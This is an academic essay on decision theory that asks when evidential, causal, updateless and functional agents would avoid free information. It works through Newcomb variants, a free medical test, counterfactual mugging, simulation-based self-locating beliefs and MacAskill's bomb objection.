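This supports part of the policy-based diagnosis. Some agents who are not evidentialists also avoid free information, and following the prior plan removes the motive in all of these problems. But in Newcomb's problem with looking, changing the decision theory also removes it, because a causal agent that updates is indifferent to looking. The avoidance therefore needs both evidentialism and updating, and we cannot tell from this case alone which of them is the mistake. Someone with independent reasons for taking one box will want to keep EDT and give up updating, while a two-boxer will want to keep updating and give up EDT. Ye describes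 a similar split over risk aversion and opaque evidence: some philosophers see the avoidance as a serious objection to the theories that lead to it, and others give up the idea that free evidence is always valuable.

### A free test that is bad news

The cat parasite example from Everitt and colleagues suggests that an evidentialist can turn down free and useful information even if it chooses its policy once, in advance, so updating is not always needed. In the example, an agent that counts its whole policy as evidence declines to pay a doctor 4 to test for the parasite and remove it, although being sick would cost 10. Half of all agents are infected. Among agents that don't see the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet one 20% of the time. Infected agents pet a kitten 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20%.

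An agent that counts only its next act as evidence gives itself a 40% chance of falling sick without ever meeting a kitten, which is the main reason it sees the doctor. An agent that also counts its plan not to pet a kitten puts that chance at 10/31, or about 32%, so it prefers staying away to paying the fee.

The size of this effect depends on how the model treats infected agents who meet no kitten. They still make a second choice, which affects nothing, and the model treats half of them as departing from the plan. If it treated them all as following the plan, staying away would be worth about −5.1 and the agent would see the doctor. It suits policy-level EDT better to treat the policy as a disposition, which an agent has whether or not it meets a kitten. On that treatment, only 20% of agents disposed not to pet kittens are infected, so staying away is worth −2 and the agent declines the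 doctor by a wider margin.

The doctor charges a fee and also removes the parasite, so declining the visit is not quite a refusal of free information. A cleaner case is easy to construct. Suppose that an illness costs 100 if it goes untreated. A treatment cures it completely but costs 80, and anyone can have it, ill or not. There is also a free test that is never wrong. In its early stages the illness makes people anxious, and anxious people are more likely to adopt a policy of taking the test. As a result, the probability of illness is 0.2 given a policy of testing and 0.1 given a policy of not testing. The policies then have these values:

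| Policy | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Never have the treatment | −10 | −20 |
| Always have the treatment | −80 | −80 |
| Have the treatment only if ill | Not available | −16 |

Policy-level EDT refuses the test because refusing is worth −10 and taking it is worth at most −16, so it would accept a loss of up to 6 to avoid the test. The invariance condition fails because going untreated is worth −10 without the test but −20 if the agent takes the test and ignores the result.

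In this case evidentialism alone is responsible for refusing the test, and updating makes no difference. An evidential agent that updated would follow the same plan after the test, having the treatment only if ill, and would refuse the test for the same reason. A causal agent would take the test. If q is its credence that it is ill, its expected loss is 100q if it goes untreated and 80q if it takes the test, so the test is better for every q above zero.

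A predictor who fills a box only for people who refuse to look gives them a reason to refuse, but nobody rewards people for refusing this test. Of 1,000 people who would have taken it, 200 are ill, and treating them costs 16,000. If all 1,000 refuse, the same 200 are ill and the cost is 20,000. A committed evidentialist could reply that this comparison holds fixed who is ill, even though an agent's choice is evidence about which group it belongs to. But evidentialists use the same kind of comparison to defend taking one box, so it is awkward for them to reject it here.

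### The tickle defence

Many evidentialists would rather say that a sensible agent takes the test, and that EDT, properly applied, recommends taking it. They rely on the tickle defence, which Eells and Jeffrey explored. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains it with a Newcomb problem in which the agent's left little finger tickles if the million is in the box. Once the agent has noticed whether its finger tickles, it learns nothing further about the box from its own choice, so the tickle "screens off" the act from the state.

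Real problems seldom include such a tickle, so Eells looked for one in the agent's own beliefs and desires. He assumed that a hidden cause can lead a rational person to a symptomatic act only by giving them beliefs and desires that favour the act. If so, a person who knows their own beliefs and desires already has the evidence that the act would provide. In Jeffrey's version, the relevant credences and desires are those the agent has at the end of deliberation.

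In the case of the free test, the anxiety can serve as the tickle. Suppose that 25% of anxious people are ill and 5% of calm people are, whether or not they adopt a policy of testing. If three-quarters of those who plan to take the test are anxious, and a quarter of those who do not, the overall figures come out at 0.2 and 0.1 as before. But an agent that knows how it feels should ignore those overall figures:

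| | Refuse the test, no treatment | Take the test, treatment only if ill |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious | −25 | −20 |
| Calm | −5 | −4 |

Either way, EDT now recommends the test. This seems to be the right account of many medical examples, in which an act correlates with an illness only because people respond to how they feel.

Whether it rescues policy-level EDT is less clear, because the agent has to learn how it feels before it chooses its policy. If the agent chooses before it knows this, the probabilities are still 0.2 and 0.1, and it chooses to refuse. Because it is updateless, it keeps refusing even if it later notices its anxiety. To get the right answer, it must update on its own state of mind before becoming updateless.

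Skyrms objected that an evidential agent might not want that self-knowledge, and the free test supports his objection. Suppose the agent could choose whether to examine its feelings. It knows that if it examined them, it would take the test whatever it found. It values testing at −16 and refusing at −10, so it prefers not to examine its feelings. The defence works only for agents that cannot help noticing how they feel, or that have some reason other than EDT to find out.

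Other critics have questioned whether deliberation does what Eells and Jeffrey needed. Huttegger finds their account of it too vague because it does not explain where the agent's final beliefs come from or what rules govern them. Skyrms had described deliberation as a loop in which an agent's growing confidence that it will choose an act changes its beliefs about the state, which changes how good each act looks, and so on. Huttegger drops one of the assumptions that Skyrms shared with Eells and Jeffrey and finds that EDT and CDT then agree more widely, but still conflict for agents who do not expect to be fully effective as agents. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) contains the further objection that even if deliberation always removed the misleading correlations, it would not always end in the right act.

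Even where it succeeds, the tickle defence creates a problem for evidentialists who want to take one box. If self-knowledge always screened off the agent's act, EDT would recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, looking would do no harm, and choosing policies in advance would be unnecessary. An evidentialist who wants to take the test but only one box therefore needs a relevant difference between the two cases. The best candidate is whether the correlation is with the choice itself or only with the feelings that precede it. A sufficiently good predictor forecasts the choice, so someone who feels drawn to both boxes but takes only one will still usually find the million. The illness affects only how people feel, so an anxious person who skips the test is just as likely to be ill as one who takes it.

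## How an agent could follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand

When the invariance condition holds, policy-level EDT gives an agent no motive to avoid a free look, but this helps only if the agent will carry out its policy. An agent that has looked and seen the million expects to gain $1,000 by taking both boxes, so something has to make it take just one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls a case a "dynamic choice problem" when each choice in a series seems to suit an agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. An agent might deal with the problem here by sticking to its plan, binding itself, following a decision theory that refers back to the plan, or holding beliefs under which the planned act still looks best when the time comes.

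### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Edward McClennen, Mark Machina and David Gauthier have argued that rational agents are resolute. As Ye describes their view, an agent should treat all its future decisions as a single problem, find the plan that is best from its current standpoint, and then carry it out.

Their main argument is that sophisticated agents give up value needlessly. Ye's cautious agent prefers the lottery L1, which pays 2, 1 or 0 depending on the state, but would switch to L2 after a free test. A sophisticated agent with these preferences will pay 0.10 to skip the test and end up with 1.90, 0.90 or −0.10. A resolute agent takes the test, keeps L1 and gets 2, 1 or 0, which is 0.10 more in every state. Gauthier and McClennen judge a way of choosing by how well it serves the aims of those who use it, so they give a result like this a lot of weight. Johanna Thoma adds that resoluteness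 lets cautious agents make individual choices that fit what they want over the long run.

Patrick Maher and Katie Steele object that resoluteness sometimes requires an agent to choose against its own preferences. Once the test has ruled out state 3, the cautious agent prefers L2 and can still choose it. They question why its earlier preference for L1 should matter now. Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld think an agent should instead be sophisticated and treat each decision as the start of a new problem. According to Ye, this is the dominant view among people who write about the value of evidence.

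Machina's version of resolute choice partly meets the objection. He holds that a risk an agent has already run can still affect what it wants now. The cautious agent has just come through a 1/2 chance of winning nothing. If it still prefers L1 because of that risk, keeping L1 does not go against its preferences. This is harder to believe of an evidential agent looking at a million dollars. It would have to prefer leaving the $1,000 because of what the box would probably have held if it were disposed to take both.

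Ye suspects, as Buchak does, that the dispute depends on what an agent is. If an agent is a collection of time-slices with separate interests, sophisticated choice seems right, and if it is one person extended over time, resolute choice does. That may well be true of weakness of will, but it is a poorer fit for Newcomb's problem with looking, because the earlier and later selves in that problem have the same interests and differ only in what they know.

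Both camps can accept Ye's own principle, because it applies only to agents that are certain to be resolute. Good's theorem also has a condition, that the agent be certain it will respond rationally to what it learns, but a rational agent can hope to meet that condition simply by being rational. The two camps disagree about whether a rational agent meets Ye's condition. A defender of sophisticated choice can therefore accept the principle and still think that rational agents sometimes pay to avoid information.

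The conditional claim is still informative because, as Ye points out, the usual arguments that cautious agents or agents with opaque evidence will avoid information all assume that the agent is sophisticated. But anyone who says that the evidential agent's mistake is updating needs the stronger claim that a rational agent would carry out the plan.

### Contracts and self-modification

An agent that cannot rely on resolve might bind itself instead. Meacham distinguishes two senses of binding. The agent might have extra options that each lead directly to the outcome of some plan, or it might have the willpower to do whatever it has planned. Willpower does not help an agent that always follows EDT. Such an agent would carry out a plan that agrees with EDT at every step anyway, and it would no longer be following EDT if it carried out a plan that conflicts with EDT at a later step.

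Extra options, such as being able to bind oneself in advance, do help. Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but God will expel her from Eden, at a cost of 10, if she takes infinitely many. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first thousand, she would get almost the full value of the apple and stay in Eden.

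Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that standard decision theory is not at fault here, and that Eve merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. An evidentialist could give the same excuse for an agent that pays not to look, since it would have no need to pay if it could bind itself. Meacham rejects this excuse, and evidentialists have their own reason to be wary of it. Causal agents who could bind themselves before the prediction would take one box and get rich too, so the excuse also covers the poverty of two-boxers, and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against them loses its force.

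Binding also has a deadline. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract. The contract makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes, which is more than the $1,000 it would gain, so an agent that has signed takes one box. Evidential agents don't sign, because in this version they can't look and will take one box anyway. For a causal agent, everything depends on the timing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and with q for the agent's credence that she has already put the million in the box, the values are as follows:

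| When the causal agent gets the offer | Sign, then take one box | Do not sign, then take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | 690,000 | 11,000 |
| After the prediction | 1,000,000q − 300,000 | 1,000,000q + 1,000 |

Before the prediction, signing can cause the predictor to fill the box. Afterwards it can't, and the contract is a waste of $301,000.

An evidential agent that will have to look into the box has a later deadline for signing the contract, which is the moment it looks. Until then, signing is evidence that the million is there, even if the predictor made her prediction long ago, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for the contract. After looking, it would refuse the contract even if it were free, because signing would cost it the extra $1,000.

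A computer program that can rewrite itself doesn't need a contract, but it faces the same deadlines. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a causal agent that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If it can rewrite itself only afterwards, it doesn't rewrite itself and defects, because changing one program no longer changes the other. In general, a causal agent will rewrite itself to do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin later, but it will keep doing badly in those that have already begun.

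This matters because anyone with a copy of the agent's original source code can create an old problem. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call Retro Blackmail, a researcher with such a copy can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A causal agent declines, because the researcher is studying the original code, which nothing the agent does now can change, and if the virus comes anyway it will be cheaper to pay. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. Depending on how one models the case, the agent might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. For a causal agent,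 any commitment made during its life comes too late to affect the prediction.

An evidential agent would accept the rewrite, since accepting it is evidence that the researcher foresaw a refusal. But the agent can protect itself only against observations it has not yet made, and only if it thinks of the problem in time, so it has no protection against a blackmail letter that arrives without warning.

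### Theories that refer back to the plan

A decision theory can avoid these deadlines by making the prior plan part of its rule. Meacham's cohesive decision theory does this with comprehensive strategies, which assign an available act to every combination of credences, utilities and options that the agent could face. Write cr₀ and u₀ for the agent's initial credences and utilities. The agent finds the strategy s with the highest value of

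Σ cr₀(w : s) u₀(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and then does what s prescribes for the problem in front of it. In the evidential version, cr₀(w : s) is the initial credence in w conditional on following s. In the causal version, it is roughly the initial credence that w would come about if the agent followed s. The evidential version is policy-level EDT with the prior standpoint fixed at the agent's initial credences.

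A resolute agent that follows standard theory ranks taking both boxes above taking one, so it needs willpower to override that ranking and take one. A cohesive agent doesn't need willpower in this sense, because taking one box is the better act by its rule.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, gets to a similar place by another route. Write D for the agent's decision procedure and x for the observation it has made. The agent chooses the act a with the highest value of

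E[U | do(D(x) = a)].

Here "do" means supposing that the procedure outputs a for x, and that everything that depends on this output, such as a forecast by someone who has studied the procedure, changes accordingly. The agent calculates the expectation from its prior credences and uses x only to identify which output it is choosing.

Under evidential cohesive decision theory, any correlation between an agent's choice and the world counts, whereas under functional decision theory a fact counts only if it depends on what the agent's decision procedure outputs. The theories give the same answer in Newcomb's problem but different answers about the free medical test that anxious people are more likely to take. The evidential cohesive agent refuses the test because a policy of testing is a sign of illness. The illness does not depend on anyone's decision procedure, so the functional agent takes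 the test, as a causal agent would.

That is an advantage for anyone who thinks free information should always be welcome. But it is hard to say in general what depends on a procedure's output. If a deterministic procedure returns "one box", we have to say what would have been true if it had returned "both boxes", and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody has a fully satisfactory account of this.

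### Updating differently

Resolve, contracts and new decision rules are all meant for an agent whose later beliefs favour the wrong act. One could instead try to change those beliefs, so that the agent still follows its prior plan when it updates and chooses afresh.

In the case of the unmarked clock, Gallow's rule leads an agent to follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand, because the agent conditionalizes on the fact that it is updating on evidence e, not on e itself. The sets of positions that the agent cannot rule out overlap, but it updates on exactly one of them. The propositions about its own updating therefore form a partition, and the arithmetic of Good's proof works again. Ye notes that, for an agent that maximizes expected utility, the plan that was best beforehand agrees with the act that is best afterwards in every state where the agent updates on e. The agent therefore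 acts as a resolute agent would, without having to commit to the plan in advance.

The rule does not help Ye's cautious agent, whose problem comes from its attitude to risk. It also does not help an evidential agent facing Newcomb's box. "Full" and "empty" already form a partition and the agent can see which is true, so conditionalizing on having seen a full box gives the same result as conditionalizing on the box being full.

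### Believing that one may be a simulation

A different change of belief does apply to Newcomb's problem. Perhaps the predictor makes her forecast by running a simulation of the agent, in which case the agent cannot be sure that it is not the simulation. If it gives this a probability of one half, even CDT recommends taking one box. As the simulation, the agent causes the predictor to put in the million, and as the real agent it gives up only $1,000, so taking one box comes out ahead by

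0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500.

Cooper and colleagues ask how far this idea extends. They start with a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor fills the box at random. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. The agent's position is then like Sleeping Beauty's, with one experience on heads and two on tails. A thirder assigns a probability of 1/3 to being the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4.

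With $1,000 in the transparent box, a thirder and a halfer who follow CDT both take only the opaque box. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead, taking one box is still the best prior policy, worth $750,000 against $650,000 for taking both. The thirder weighs a 1/3 chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000 against a 2/3 chance of giving up $400,000, and takes one box. The halfer sees only a 1/4 chance of causing the gain and a 3/4 chance of giving up the $400,000, and takes both. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already proved that thirding works in general when the only other agents are exact copies.

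To go beyond exact copies, Cooper and colleagues let the behaviour of a predictor, a twin or anything else be a function of the agent's policy, which may be random, and prove results for three kinds of function. The first kind amounts to sampling the agent's act a fixed number of times and applying a rule to the samples, which is possible exactly when the function is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. The agent can then think of the others as running that many simulations of it, and if it divides its credence as a thirder would, CDT allows the best prior policy. If the function is merely continuous, the agent can approximate it ever more closely with simulations, and some sequence of policies that CDT allows in the approximations converges to the set of best policies. If the function is differentiable, the agent can assign itself suitable beliefs directly, without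 supposing that anything simulates it, and CDT again allows the best policy.

The test can allow several policies at once, because a policy passes if no act in it looks worse than an alternative when the agent expects to follow that policy. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, Dorothea is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora. Theodora has to choose twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only Theodora cooperates and 0 if only Dorothea does. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea, following the majority with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise.

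| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Prior expected utility | Does CDT with these beliefs allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The best policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and the worst is to cooperate with probability about 0.36. CDT allows both, so an agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can follow the best prior policy without violating CDT. But neither CDT nor those beliefs will lead it to that policy.

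Cooper and colleagues also prove that CDT sometimes rejects the only policy that is best beforehand. In at least one problem with a discontinuous function, this happens whichever theory of self-locating belief the agent holds, as long as the theory is faithful and not fanciful. They call a theory faithful if an agent who holds it always gives some credence to being an exact copy of itself that might exist, and takes its own act to make that copy more likely to act the same way. They call a theory fanciful if an agent who holds it ever gives credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. They also show that their positive results require others to randomize independently each time they act.

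A small example shows why a jump causes trouble. An agent can take 1 for certain or let a partner decide whether it gets 2 or nothing. The partner gives 2 only to agents that have no chance of letting her decide. The best policy is always to take the 1. But an agent that is sure it will do so must also believe that the partner would give it 2, and so, by causal reasoning, it would gain by letting her decide just this once. Supposing that it might be the partner's forecast does not help, because under this policy the partner never gets to decide anything.

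### Self-locating beliefs and EDT

These theorems are about CDT, and less is known about EDT. The same idea can help an evidential agent in some cases. Suppose a perfect predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box, and fills the real box only if the simulated agent takes just that box. An agent that sees a million dollars doesn't know whether it is in the simulation. If it takes both boxes, it must be in the simulation, because the predictor would have left the real box empty. The real agent will then get $1,000. If it takes one box, the real agent gets the million. So it takes one box, even though it has updated on everything it saw, and it has no reason to avoid looking.

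For EDT, though, thirding can be the wrong way to divide credence. Take the blackmail letter about termites, and suppose that the sender makes her forecast by simulating an owner who is reading the letter. Someone reading the letter may then be the simulation. With the same figures as before, an owner who follows EDT calculates these expected losses:

| | If the owner pays | If the owner refuses |
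|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 6,020 | 19,802 |
| Halfer | 10,990 | 10,000 |

The thirder pays and the halfer refuses. The halfer's figures match those calculated beforehand, because the simulation reads a letter whether or not there are termites, so a halfer learns nothing about termites from reading one. A thirder gives extra weight to worlds with two readers, then treats the act as evidence about which worlds those are. This fits Briggs's proof that halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books.

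That proof does not extend to cases like Conitzer's coloured rooms, and Cooper and colleagues mention a similar limit on their own approach. If twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wear shoes of different colours, each can tell which one she is by looking down. CDT will then lead her to the best policy only if she can still believe that she might be the other twin. Cooper and colleagues note that such differences can cause trouble for EDT too. An agent that relies on this approach may have to hold beliefs that its evidence gives it no other reason to hold.

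### Doubting one's future self

So far we have assumed that the agent knows how it will update and choose. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that an agent usually shouldn't be so sure of this, and that doubt about it is enough to make refusing free information rational in some cases. The agents in Neth's cases maximize expected utility, and their acts provide no evidence about the state of the world.

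Ann knows that someone will toss a fair coin twice. She may bet on either result of the second toss, winning $1 or losing $2, or she may decline to bet. She can choose to look at the first toss before she decides. If she looks and updates correctly, she will still be 50% confident of heads on the second toss, and she will decline. But she gives a small probability ε to committing the gambler's fallacy, in which case seeing heads would make her 90% confident of tails on the second toss, and seeing tails would make her 90% confident of heads. She would then make a bet that, by her present credences, loses 50 cents on average. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, so she does better not to look.

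An agent who doubts that she will update correctly can also have reason to avoid useful information. In another of Neth's cases, the coin has an unknown bias, and the first toss should make Ann two-thirds confident that the second will land the same way. A bet on that outcome that wins or loses $1 is then worth 33 cents. She can also make a bet that wins $2 or loses $10, which is worth −$2 at two-thirds confidence, but she would prefer it if the first toss made her 95% confident. (Neth's figure is 90%, at which the two bets tie.) If she thinks the chance of such an overreaction is more than 1/7, she should refuse to look at the first toss.

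Neth proves that the problem is general under two assumptions. The first is that outcomes of every value between 0 and 1 are possible. The second is that, given what the agent learns, how it updates is independent of which act is in fact best. Then, if an agent has any doubt that it will conditionalize, a free observation has negative value for some set of options. Under the second assumption, such doubt also never makes information more valuable. An agent can have this doubt even if it is certain that it will be rational, because it may be unsure whether rationality requires conditionalization.

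Neth assumes that Ann is sophisticated. If she were certain to carry out a plan of declining no matter what she saw, looking would do her no harm, however she updated. But Neth's reasons for uncertainty about updating, which include brain damage, drugs and ordinary evidence that people like oneself make mistakes, are equally reasons to doubt that she would carry out the plan.

Very little doubt is enough. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem with looking forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and is right 99% of the time. The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty, which is worth $10 more than not looking. Now let δ be the probability that the agent would give in and take both boxes on seeing the million, and suppose that the predictor foresees this as reliably as anything else. Looking is then worth

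990,010 − 979,010δ,

compared with 990,000 for taking one box without looking. The agent should look only if δ is below about 1 in 98,000. Few people could be that sure of leaving $1,000 on the table.

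## Acting against what one knows

An updateless agent has no reason to avoid free information, but it sometimes has to act on a plan after learning that the plan has failed. In Newcomb's problem with looking, this is usually easy to accept, because an agent that leaves the $1,000 behind nearly always gets $1 million. In other problems, the agent takes a sure loss for the sake of a possibility that it knows did not occur.

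### Paying on tails

Counterfactual mugging, the case with which Nesov helped to start updateless decision theory, works just as well with a reward of $1,000 instead of $10,000. The predictor still asks for $100 if the coin lands tails, and on heads she still rewards only an agent that would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings no benefit at all.

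*Counterfactual Mugging* rules out the usual reasons for paying. The agent hears of the offer only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract beforehand, and it will never get such an offer again. Nesov also asks readers to assume that the coin was bound to land tails, so that no copy of the agent in another branch of reality collects the reward. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate. If she is right with probability r, paying is worth 500r − 50 and refusing is worth 500(1 − r), so paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.55.

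Suppose that the agent has to say yes or no to the deal and can first look at the coin for free. If it says yes without looking, it must hand over $100 if the coin landed tails. An updating evidential agent that doesn't look says yes, because its yes is evidence that the predictor foresaw a yes. With a near-perfect predictor, saying yes is worth about $450. But if the agent looked and saw tails, it would say no. The predictor would have foreseen this too, so looking is worth nothing, and the agent would pay up to $450 to avoid seeing the coin. A causal agent doesn't have this motive if the predictor has already made her forecast, because, as *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, it refuses whether or not it has seen the coin.

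An updateless agent looks at the coin and pays if it sees tails. The table compares it with two updating evidential agents, one of which paid $200 not to look.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updating agent that pays $200 not to look | $800 | −$300 | $250 |
| Updating agent that looks | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Updateless agent that looks | $1,000 | −$100 | $450 |

The agent that keeps the coin covered also hands over $100 on tails, though it doesn't know when it agrees that the coin has landed that way. The updateless agent therefore does better by the amount of the fee, however the coin lands. On tails, it does worse only than the agent that looks and refuses, which never wins anything on heads. Looking puts that agent at a disadvantage because the predictor foresees its refusal. An agent that would agree to pay with the coin covered has no reason to avoid looking if it would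 also pay after seeing tails.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an equivalent card game in which nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and she may show it to Bob, who reasons well about how she plays. She loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is high. If the card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she shows her low cards, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, and she loses $1. Always hiding costs her 25 cents a game, while showing only low cards costs her 50 cents on average. So to keep Bob from learning when her card is high, Alice also has to hide her low cards, even though she would gain by showing them.

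### An empty box in plain view

Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with two see-through boxes. It is the same as Newcomb's problem with looking, except that the agent cannot choose not to look. Suppose the agent sees that the large box is empty. It can take the $1,000 from the small box or leave with nothing.

The predictor's rule determines whether the best policy leaves the $1,000 when the large box is empty. For each of the four rules discussed earlier, the table gives the value of the best policy that leaves the $1,000 in that case and of the best policy that takes it. The predictor is again right 99% of the time.

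| What the predictor does | Leave the $1,000 if the box is empty | Take the $1,000 if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts the choice on seeing a full box | 990,000 | 990,010 |
| Forecasts the choice on seeing an empty box | 990,990 | 11,000 |
| Fills the box only for one-boxing in both cases | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Forecasts the actual act | 990,000 | 500,500 |

If the predictor looks only at what the agent would do with a full box, the updateless agent takes the $1,000 when the box is empty, because leaving it would achieve nothing. Under the other three rules, the best policy is to leave the money even then, and an agent that follows it gets nothing about once in a hundred times.

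These rules are easy to mix up. In *Coherent Care* (27 February 2026), Demski describes a predictor who considers only what the agent would choose on seeing a full box, but then has the updateless agent leave the small box even when the large one is empty. Demski adds in a footnote that the variants make little difference on most theories. However, the choice of variant matters a great deal for an agent who sees that the large box is empty.

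One compromise is to keep the plans that benefit you and drop those that hurt you. David Gauthier, a defender of resolute choice, held a view of this kind, according to *An Opinionated Introduction to Newcombology*, an online survey of such problems. Suppose that a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him once you are there. Gauthier thought you should pay, because you are still better off than if you had never committed to paying. He thought you should not pay on tails in counterfactual mugging, because you would have been better off without the commitment.

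An agent that follows Gauthier's rule leaves the $1,000 beside a full box and takes it from beside an empty one. This is the right policy if the predictor considers only the choice on seeing a full box. But if she considers the choice on seeing an empty box, she foresees that the agent will take the $1,000 and usually leaves the large box empty. The agent can then expect only about $11,000. If it reasons evidentially beforehand, it will pay a large sum to keep the box closed, as it will to keep the coin covered. The compromise works only where the observation that tempts the agent to abandon its plan is good news.

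### MacAskill's bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that no rational agent would accept such losses. His *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) defends a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what state it is in and what each act's payoff will be should choose the act with the highest payoff. Someone who has seen tails, or an empty box, is certain of both.

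His main example is much harsher than either. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but it holds a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted that the agent would take the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice cannot affect its reputation or any later dealings. Under functional decision theory, the agent should take the left box, even though it will burn to death.

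As one commenter on the critique noted, MacAskill doesn't make clear what the agent sees in the predictor's simulation. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) repairs the example by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Policy-level EDT then gives the same advice. A policy of taking the left box carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Anyone who will run a tiny risk of death to save $100, as people do when they drive across town for a bargain, faces the same problem at some level of predictor accuracy, even if they say that no amount of money could make up for burning to death.

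An updating evidential agent takes the right box when it sees the bomb. It would also pay up to about $100 to have the boxes closed before it looked, because it would then take the left box and expect it to be empty. So the bomb case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with looking, but the outcome is far worse when the predictor is wrong.

After looking into Newcomb's box, the agent is certain of every payoff, and Guaranteed Payoffs requires it to take both boxes. This is why an evidential agent expects to lose so much by looking. An agent therefore cannot take one box for evidential reasons when the contents are hidden, obey Guaranteed Payoffs, and also be willing to look when looking is free. MacAskill would keep Guaranteed Payoffs, but an evidentialist who wants to welcome all free information has to reject it and accept the advice about the bomb. I suspect many will find that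 harder than paying a lost $100.

Most of MacAskill's other objections concern how functional decision theory treats algorithms. He imagines, for example, a predictor who knows that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. Policy-level EDT counts every correlation, so it avoids this objection, but counting every correlation is a disadvantage in cases like the free medical test.

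He also argues that judging acts by one's prior gives absurd results in ordinary life. If I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus, my prior still seems to favour avocado. Demski answers in the comments that this confuses an act with a policy. The policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" has higher expected value under the prior than "choose avocado whatever I learn", so an updateless agent that learns it prefers hummus will choose hummus.

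In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes a complaint similar to MacAskill's about the bomb. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, but functional decision theory forbids paying because people who would refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz replies that "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table", since the victim can only choose between paying and ruin.

In another of his cases, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and reasoned in the same way. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and that he would have had only a 5% chance of existing if men who reason like him had no children. If he doesn't yet know that he exists, a policy of having children is worth 10 to him and a policy of having none is worth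 5. Functional decision theory therefore recommends having children and being miserable, even though he already exists and nothing he does now could change that. Policy-level EDT recommends the same if his own policy is equally good evidence about his father's and he evaluates policies as if he didn't yet know that he exists.

### One question or two

MacAskill suggests that both sides may be right because one is asking which act is right and the other is asking what sort of person it is best to be. On his "global" version of causal decision theory, the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be to defect, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He compares this to chess, where checkmate defines winning but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only of checkmate. On this view, the best policy in counterfactual mugging is to pay on tails, the best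 act on tails is to refuse, and these answers do not conflict.

Describing the dispute as one between acts and policies hides part of the disagreement. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing a policy has no special effect if the agent has already conditioned on its observation. If an agent that has seen tails evaluates policies by its current credences, paying on tails is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it prefers the policy of refusing. The figure of $450 comes from the agent's earlier credences, which give heads a probability of one half. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which credences should guide the choice, and that question arises for single acts as well as for policies.

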